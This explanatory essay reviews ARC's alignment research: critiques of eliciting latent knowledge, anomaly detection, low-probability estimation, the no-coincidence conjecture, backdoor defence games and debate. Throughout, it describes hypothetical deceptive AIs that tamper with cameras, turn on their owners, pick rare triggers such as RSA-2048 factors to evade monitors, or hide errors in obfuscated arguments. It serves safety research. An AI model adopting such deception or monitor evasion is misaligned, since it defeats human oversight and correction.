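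Matolcsi also asked how the search for explanations would select what to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. A search rewarded for good explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never explain why the model deceives people. In 2025 ARC hoped that a measure of quality would direct the search towards the important parts, but nobody had designed one.

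The 2026 reply said that ARC no longer needed this. It now imagines a family of estimators

G*ₘ*(*X* | π),

where *X* is the quantity to estimate, *m* is the amount of computation allowed and π is the explanation. For a network with a trillion parameters, π would also have roughly a trillion and would help answer typical questions about the network. A question that takes *n* bits to specify might need up to *n* more bits of explanation. Unimportant details would go into the extra computation and stay out of π.

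This removes Matolcsi's problem by requiring π to do much more, namely to account for all of the structure the network has learned. The researcher admitted that such changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and "shift the difficulty to the earlier steps". Shifting the difficulty is a fair way to reduce a problem here, because it is clear which steps are now harder and ARC is working on them, but it is also a reason not to count the later steps as solved.

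There are two smaller objections. First, an AI may use the internet or hire people, so an explanation of its success may have to include the fact that somebody competent did the job. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" fits both protecting the diamond and tampering with the cameras. ARC replied that it would learn facts about the environment much as the AI does, and that it doesn't promise to align any AI that an aligned AI builds. Second, Matolcsi pointed out that ARC has to build its explanation while the network trains. A company that reuses an old base model might then have to train a new one from scratch.

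### Whether explanations would be enough

Even good explanations might not detect tampering. In his second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks with nanobots, which never appeared in the training examples. The AI uses its own nanobots to save the diamond. Because the diamond is still there for a very unusual reason, the monitor might raise a false alarm. ARC agreed that such false alarms would happen, though Matolcsi expected more of them than his colleagues did.

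ARC's proposed remedy uses the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If the AI planned to fake the pictures from two cameras and someone deletes half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest plan might let a thief succeed, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi called this clever but saw several problems:

- A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion possible subsets, so the monitor would need an efficient way to search them.
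- An AI that hires someone to do all the tampering may leave no half-finished version to find.
- If a robber is also trying to tamper, deleting half of an honest AI's defences could leave the cameras in disagreement.

ARC had no answer to the last problem when Matolcsi wrote. He also doubted that the method would catch a deceptive AI that suddenly turned on its owners. Such an AI might have behaved well in training because that helped it gain power, and it would turn on them for the same reason.

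ARC also studied an easier version called safe distillation, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answers and a monitor has to detect quickly when a faster model's answers would differ. Matolcsi thought even this was infeasible in the worst case. A strong chess program often chooses the same move as an exhaustive search of every possible game, but he couldn't imagine matching the program's internal workings to the steps of that search.

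His third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, argues that the other use of explanations has problems too. Suppose three properties of a prompt trigger a catastrophe together, and each appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If they are independent, the chance that a prompt has all three is

(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

If the properties tend to occur together, the true figure could be one in a million, 125,000 times higher. A sample of 10,000 prompts would still have about a 99% chance of containing no such prompt. ARC replied that it needs to know only as much about such correlations as the model does. Matolcsi found this reasonable for preventing a planned betrayal but not for predicting accidents, because a model may not know how often it will malfunction.

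A deceptive AI could also choose a trigger that almost any distribution would leave out. In an old example of Christiano's, the AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Any distribution developers construct beforehand gives the right factors an astronomically small probability, so training against the estimate would hardly change the AI's plan. ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated kind of estimate, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

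He then considered extracting the AI's own estimate of how likely the trigger is. A deceptive AI wouldn't willingly reveal this estimate, so extracting it is an ELK problem. If ARC needs to solve ELK to make low probability estimation work, this part of the chain is circular.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a newer plan that would break the circle if it worked. According to ARC's 2026 account, whenever the model learns a fact during training, the estimator should learn it too. If the model discovers a chemical that damages the ozone layer and plans to use it, the estimate should reflect that danger without anyone having to ask the model. But ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into better estimates.

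### Which links hold

The 2026 account identifies two further steps that ARC has barely examined. One is applying its methods to real data instead of idealized inputs. The other, which the account calls the most neglected part of the agenda, is defining what the AI should aim for. Developers would need a mathematical function that scores outcomes and rewards making the world good rather than making the user *think* it is good. ELK began with almost the same distinction, between a safe diamond and a convincing picture of one. ARC now treats mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. If ARC leaves it out, another part of the plan has to make the distinction.

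| Link in the chain | Where it stands | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solving ELK would help align AI. | Argued for | Developers could reject plans that only look good, but they would also need robustness. |
| Narrow, unambiguous answers are enough. | Argued for | People who stay safe and in control can decide the rest later. |
| Ontology identification is a large part of narrow ELK. | Left open | ARC never knew how large a part it was and has dropped most of its early approaches. |
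| Every important behaviour has a usable explanation. | Assumed | Examples from mathematics support it, but ARC has no general argument. |
| Explanations would let a monitor detect tampering. | Mostly set aside | Nobody has stated the idea precisely. |
| Low estimates of catastrophe would make AI safe where stakes are high. | Argued for in part | Extremely rare triggers remain unsolved. |
| The methods will work on real data and with a suitable goal. | Assumed | ARC has spent little time on either. |

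An ARC member who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 thought a formal framework for heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if ARC revised its plans for using it. After more discussion, he conceded that any realistic use of the framework in alignment would have to deal with facts learned from data. ARC could therefore succeed at explaining networks that do pure computation and still be unable to say how much of the alignment problem it had solved.

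## Replacing plausibility with a statement that can be proved or refuted

ARC's plan for explaining neural networks depends on the belief that surprising mathematical facts always have explanations. Builders and breakers could argue about this for years, because neither "surprising" nor "explanation" is defined. ARC has therefore tried to restate the belief in exact mathematical terms. Others have defined games about alignment with rules precise enough that who wins can be proved mathematically instead of being decided by a judge.

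### Estimates that new arguments can change

A heuristic argument often starts by treating facts as independent, then corrects the estimate for any connection somebody points out. One example in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If the two numbers in a pair were independent, both would be prime in about 1 of every 13.8², or 191, pairs.

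The two numbers' chances of being prime aren't independent, because if one number is odd, so is the other. This doubles the estimate to about 1 in 95. If divisibility by 3 were independent, 3 would divide neither number in four-ninths of pairs, but the true share is one-third, so the estimate falls to about 1 in 127. Corrections for 5, 7 and larger primes bring it to about 1 in 145. A further correction that still mattered for very large numbers would contradict a well-known conjecture by Hardy and Littlewood.

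A second example is SHA-256, a widely used function that scrambles any message into 256 bits. A random message should produce 256 zeros with probability about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Arguments that change this estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but an argument that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in codebreaking.

This would give builders and breakers a more disciplined way to disagree. A breaker who thought an estimate of safety was too optimistic would have to point out a connection it left out, and everyone could see how much the estimate changed. But nobody has a general rule for reading such arguments that works for both neural networks and primes.

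### The no-coincidence conjecture

The no-coincidence principle behind the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* restates a narrow version of this idea as a precise conjecture.

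The conjecture is about circuits of simple logic gates that turn 3*n* bits into another 3*n* bits. The circuits are reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output. Call a circuit zero-avoiding if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a checking algorithm V, which reads a circuit *C* and a string of advice π. V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of what it reads. It also meets two conditions:

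1. For every zero-avoiding circuit *C*, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, there is no such π.

To see why a zero-avoiding circuit is surprising, imagine that a random circuit simply shuffles all the possible strings of 3*n* bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, because the other 2*n* bits can be anything. Each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The expected number of these hits is therefore

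2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ,

and the chance of having none is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

When *n* is 20, a random circuit should have about a million hits, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 10^455,000. ARC suggests using random circuits with *n*² layers of *n* small gates. There are at most about 10^70,000 such circuits when *n* is 20, so chance alone shouldn't make any of them zero-avoiding.

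Yet zero-avoiding circuits exist. One example is a circuit that flips every bit, and the complete explanation is that it turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that every zero-avoiding circuit has some structure that a reasonably short π can describe.

Some people object that many mathematical facts are true for no particular reason. Such facts don't contradict the conjecture if they aren't surprising enough. For example, 10 bits can specify 1,024 different computations, so we should expect about 10 of them to have any given 1-in-100 property, and those 10 need no explanation. Zero-avoiding circuits do need one, because they are too rare for the number of circuits to account for them.

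The advice doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and shuffles the other 2*n* with no recognizable pattern. Only 2ⁿ strings of those 2*n* bits end in *n* zeros, so the expected number that the circuit maps to a string also ending in *n* zeros is 1, and the chance of none is 1/e, or about 37%. V has to accept the circuits that are zero-avoiding by luck, and the only structure π can point to is the unchanged bits, so V will also accept the other 63%, which aren't zero-avoiding. A proof checker could never accept those, but V is allowed to as long as such circuits are rare.

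ARC arrived at this wording by breaking earlier ones, much as it broke proposals for ELK. It first considered circuits with a single output bit that is always 1. That version was too easy, because V could ignore the advice and try a few random inputs. Many random circuits also give the same output on nearly every input, so an output that is always 1 isn't surprising. ARC then tried circuits with *n* output bits that are never all zero, which solved the first problem but not the second. Reversible circuits seem to solve both. If somebody finds another trick that makes the conjecture trivially true, ARC will want to revise it again.

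### Who could settle the conjecture

A statement this exact should be easier to settle than an argument about plausibility, but there are serious obstacles to both proving and refuting it. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit is zero-avoiding by luck. ARC still thinks it's realistic to find a particular V that probably works.

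Refuting the conjecture would require solving a famous open problem, unless zero-avoiding circuits are common. Some puzzles have solutions that are easy to check. If NP = coNP, then whenever such a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Every zero-avoiding circuit would then have a short proof that it is zero-avoiding. V could check these proofs, so the conjecture would be true as long as zero-avoiding circuits are rare. Refuting it would therefore require showing either that these circuits are common, which would make them useless as an example of coincidence, or that NP ≠ coNP, which would also prove that P ≠ NP.

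To refute the conjecture, a critic would have to show that *every* V misses some circuit. Describing an infinite family of zero-avoiding circuits and proving that they all have the property would not be enough, because a different V could accept that proof as advice. A more realistic attack might show that the conjecture fails under an assumption cryptographers already believe.

This conjecture doesn't seem to be among the many long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that AI systems settled during 2026. It could be made stronger in several ways. The 99% figure is fairly arbitrary, and the conjecture might still be true if V could accept only an exponentially small share of random circuits. But raising it to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. ARC also suspects that π needs to be only slightly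 longer than the circuit's description.

A version about neural networks would be closer to ARC's purpose. It would need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise an odd pattern of outputs wouldn't be surprising. With the usual settings, very wide networks have this property exactly when their activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies, averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, must be shifted down by about 0.4 to meet it.

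### Competing with random samples

Even if the conjecture is true, it only guarantees that explanations exist. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center set itself a more practical standard, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose developers want to know a model's average output, such as the share of inputs on which it causes a catastrophe. The usual method is to run the model on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, an algorithm that analyses the model's structure can always do at least as well in about the same time.

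More exactly, let M be a type of model with parameters θ, and let it take a context *c* as well as a random input *x*. For every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. For every ε > 0, they meet three conditions:

1. G takes at most about as long as running the model 1/ε² times, up to a constant factor.
2. Averaged over random contexts, G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output over *x*.
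3. G is mechanistic.

The context prevents cheating. In ARC's first version, which had no context, π could contain the average output and G could copy it. But if contexts are 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages, one for each context, which is far too many for π to contain.

For example, suppose a circuit reads 100 bits but only the first 10 affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those 10 bits. Given only the explanation that the other 90 bits don't matter, G can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer, whereas sampling would need about 10,000 inputs just to distinguish 49% from 50%.

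The third condition is the weak point, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, an estimator is mechanistic if it never relies on unchecked cases resembling the checked ones. ARC's June 2026 account of its research illustrates this with the question of whether numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and 520 score +1 while 480 score −1, the total is 40. Sampling then estimates the average score as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts with a heuristic argument that the average is zero and that the scores are unrelated. It therefore treats the unchecked scores as averaging zero, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

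If the scores were related after all, this estimate could be very bad, but ARC claims that a better argument would then exist to correct it. When ARC published the example, nobody had proved that the scores are unrelated, though ARC noted that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. An AI-assisted proof settled that hypothesis in November. The estimate was reasonable before the proof existed, and ARC wants to automate this kind of reasoning.

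Another version of the principle also requires that π can be found. An explaining algorithm tracks the model's training and builds the explanation, using at most proportionally as much compute as the training. If the two use the same amount, the total doubles. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, although it is more than the "little" increase that the ELK report hoped for.

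Unlike a round of the builder-breaker game, a theorem can establish success by showing that some mechanistic estimator matches sampling for a particular type of network. But nobody can prove that no such estimator exists for another type of network until somebody defines "mechanistic".

### Theorems about random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved two theorems of this kind in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Their estimator starts with the known distribution of the inputs and estimates the means and correlations of the activations layer by layer, without running any input through the network. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how the activations depart from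 a normal distribution.

For a network with *n* neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². The first theorem shows that a mechanistic estimator can match this time. The second theorem reduces the time to a multiple of *n*/ε², as long as ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*² as *n* grows. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, the estimator in the second theorem would be 1,000 times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors.

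Both theorems assume random weights, normally distributed inputs, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. They also guarantee accuracy only on average over random networks, so the estimator can still be wrong about an unusual one. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues instead used ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Their methods beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer, which is encouraging for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

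Deeper networks are harder to handle. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance, is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *K* is the highest order of cumulant they track. If *K* is 3, doubling the number of layers makes this bound eight times larger.

Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep and closed on 17 October 2026. Each estimate could use 2⁴¹ arithmetic operations, enough to run about 65,000 random inputs through the network at two operations per weight, so entrants had a definite standard to beat.

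Judging this contest requires much less discretion than judging ELK proposals did in 2022, because algorithms are judged by their measured error. Some discretion remains, because one kind of prize is for ARC's favourite algorithmic idea, and ARC warned that entrants could cheat its program for counting operations, for instance by changing the counts held in memory.

A random network hasn't learned anything, so it can't have learned to deceive. ARC hopes to start from an estimate for the random network and update it at each step of training. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, where training changes only the second layer. In its June 2026 account, ARC called continued failure to understand simple examples of learned structure "a huge red flag".

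### Games with a provable winner

Researchers can also keep both players and make the rules exact. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, does this for backdoors, hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a particular input called the trigger. The game goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a function from an agreed class and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
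2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class, which gives a different answer on the trigger but the same answer on almost all other inputs.
4. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which it is.

Suppose the class contains only functions that answer "yes" to numbers above some cutoff. The original cutoff is 0.5, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the trigger is 0.8, the attacker must move the cutoff past 0.8, which changes the answer for 30% of inputs. An attacker who may change at most 1% of answers can succeed only if the trigger is within 0.01 of the cutoff, which happens about 2% of the time. The defender can therefore do well by raising an alarm only for inputs very close to the cutoff.

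In general, a defender with unlimited computing power can win if the class of functions is simple in roughly the way that makes a class learnable from examples. A defender with limited computing power can't protect general circuits, assuming the strong form of program scrambling that defeated several ELK proposals is possible, but can still protect some simpler classes, such as decision trees.

These results prove which side wins, but they depend on the attacker not choosing the trigger. A deceptive AI could choose its own trigger, as in Christiano's example of an AI that waits for the factors of RSA-2048. A builder who relied on the theorem would have to explain why a random trigger is a good model of that AI's trigger.

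Another theorem addresses obfuscated arguments, a known counterexample to AI safety via debate. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and they can split a hard claim into smaller ones until the judge can check one. A breaker can object that a dishonest debater could split a false claim into 1,000 steps and hide an error in one of them so well that nobody can find it. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but not know which step is wrong.

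*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the error. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If the prover presents 1,000 suspicious steps, the estimator can give each a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. A dishonest prover gains little by disputing any single estimate.

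They proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as the opponent uses, under a stability assumption, which is roughly that small errors in the estimates for the parts don't change the verdict on the whole. The 1,000-step argument would violate this assumption even if every step were true, because lowering the estimate for each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the estimate for the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An honest prover with only that argument could therefore lose.

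This seems better than arguing about whether obfuscated arguments are plausible. Where the assumption is true, the old counterexample no longer works. A breaker now has to find important questions whose true answers have no stable argument. Whether many such questions exist is a narrower issue than whether debate works.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that its plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because people have eventually explained essentially every surprising computational experiment of the kind mathematicians and physicists study.

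The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, and Christiano hopes it could also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. He gives this bet less than even odds.

Christiano's estimate of about 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals also includes the chance of reaching them in time and of making the methods work on real data. If, to use invented numbers, the first bet had a 90% chance and the second 40%, both would succeed 36% of the time, and everything else would need about a 28% chance for the total to be 10%. The remaining work would then be the most doubtful part. Christiano thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

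Christiano calls the plan a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. ARC could learn in that time whether it can explain small trained networks, though nobody is likely to refute the no-coincidence conjecture that soon. Christiano said that explaining the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of very simple ones, would be a huge milestone. He is also prepared to give up on a method if the compute it needs grows faster than the compute needed for training.

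These are much clearer tests than ARC had for ELK, but failing them wouldn't refute either bet. The explanations might exist, and might even be easy to find with a method nobody at ARC has thought of. A year without success would be evidence against the plan, but with the same weaknesses as a breaker's unsuccessful search has as evidence for a proposal.

ARC may also learn the result too late to try something else. Patel (2026) reported in *Paul Christiano* that if nobody slows AI development, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, so an approach with a 10% chance may still be worth pursuing alongside others.

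Several readers of *Returning to ARC* asked how explanations would help with alignment. One argued that even a complete account of a model's computation isn't enough to identify which parts matter, because that depends on what people want and on who else the model's actions affect. Christiano's answers to related questions partly address this objection. He said the estimator would give a chess program a lower chance of winning in games where it wasn't trying to win, but would never output the statement that it "isn't trying". Similarly, developers worried about a takeover could use the estimator to find the probability that an investigation would uncover something horribly wrong, and this probability should jump when the model starts trying to take over.

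This doesn't work if the model can also fool the investigators. To handle this case, ARC would need a way to refer to the real diamond that causes the camera's pictures, instead of to the pictures. Christiano has some ideas for doing this but says they are far from a complete story. ARC could therefore win both bets, prove that its estimates are accurate, and still be unable to ask the question ELK was meant to answer.

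### What security proofs leave out

A cryptographic security proof can be correct without making a system secure, because it covers only attackers who act within a stated model. Real attackers can do things the model leaves out, such as measuring how long a computer takes to decrypt a message. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Wei Dai asked why the comparison with cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made Dai.

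Christiano replied that the failures of practical systems he knew of were much less subtle than the attacks theorists worry about. He expected that if theorists had examined a system closely, somebody had usually described the relevant attack before anyone built it. The main problem was that people didn't prioritize security enough.

He suggested testing this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, by comparing a published security proof with a modern implementation. He listed four possibilities: the proof has no important weakness, people already know of one, an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort, or an expert could find one with significant effort. After a quick look at the paper, he guessed that people already knew of an important weakness, or that nobody had cared enough to look for one and a layperson could find it.

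If Christiano is right about SSH, even incomplete proofs are quite useful, because anyone can see what they leave out by comparing their assumptions with the real system. Christiano had written proofs that rule out large classes of attack without trying to cover all of them, and he didn't think people expected more. Dai's worry still applies when nobody notices that an assumption is false, because a proof can then give people more confidence than an informal argument would without making the system any safer.

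Christiano also doubted how far the comparison with cryptography goes. Cryptographers defend against adversaries who already exist, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to avoid creating one. In one respect, this makes assumptions harder to choose in alignment, because cryptographers can study real attackers, while a theorem about a future AI needs assumptions about an adversary that training may or may not produce.

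Anyone using the theorems about random networks to support a real model's safety would have to check whether they still apply. Training has changed the model's weights, its inputs come from people, and it may be much deeper relative to its width than the networks in the experiments. A breaker can base an attack on any of these differences without disputing the proof, and the builder and breaker would again have to decide which of the resulting failures are plausible.
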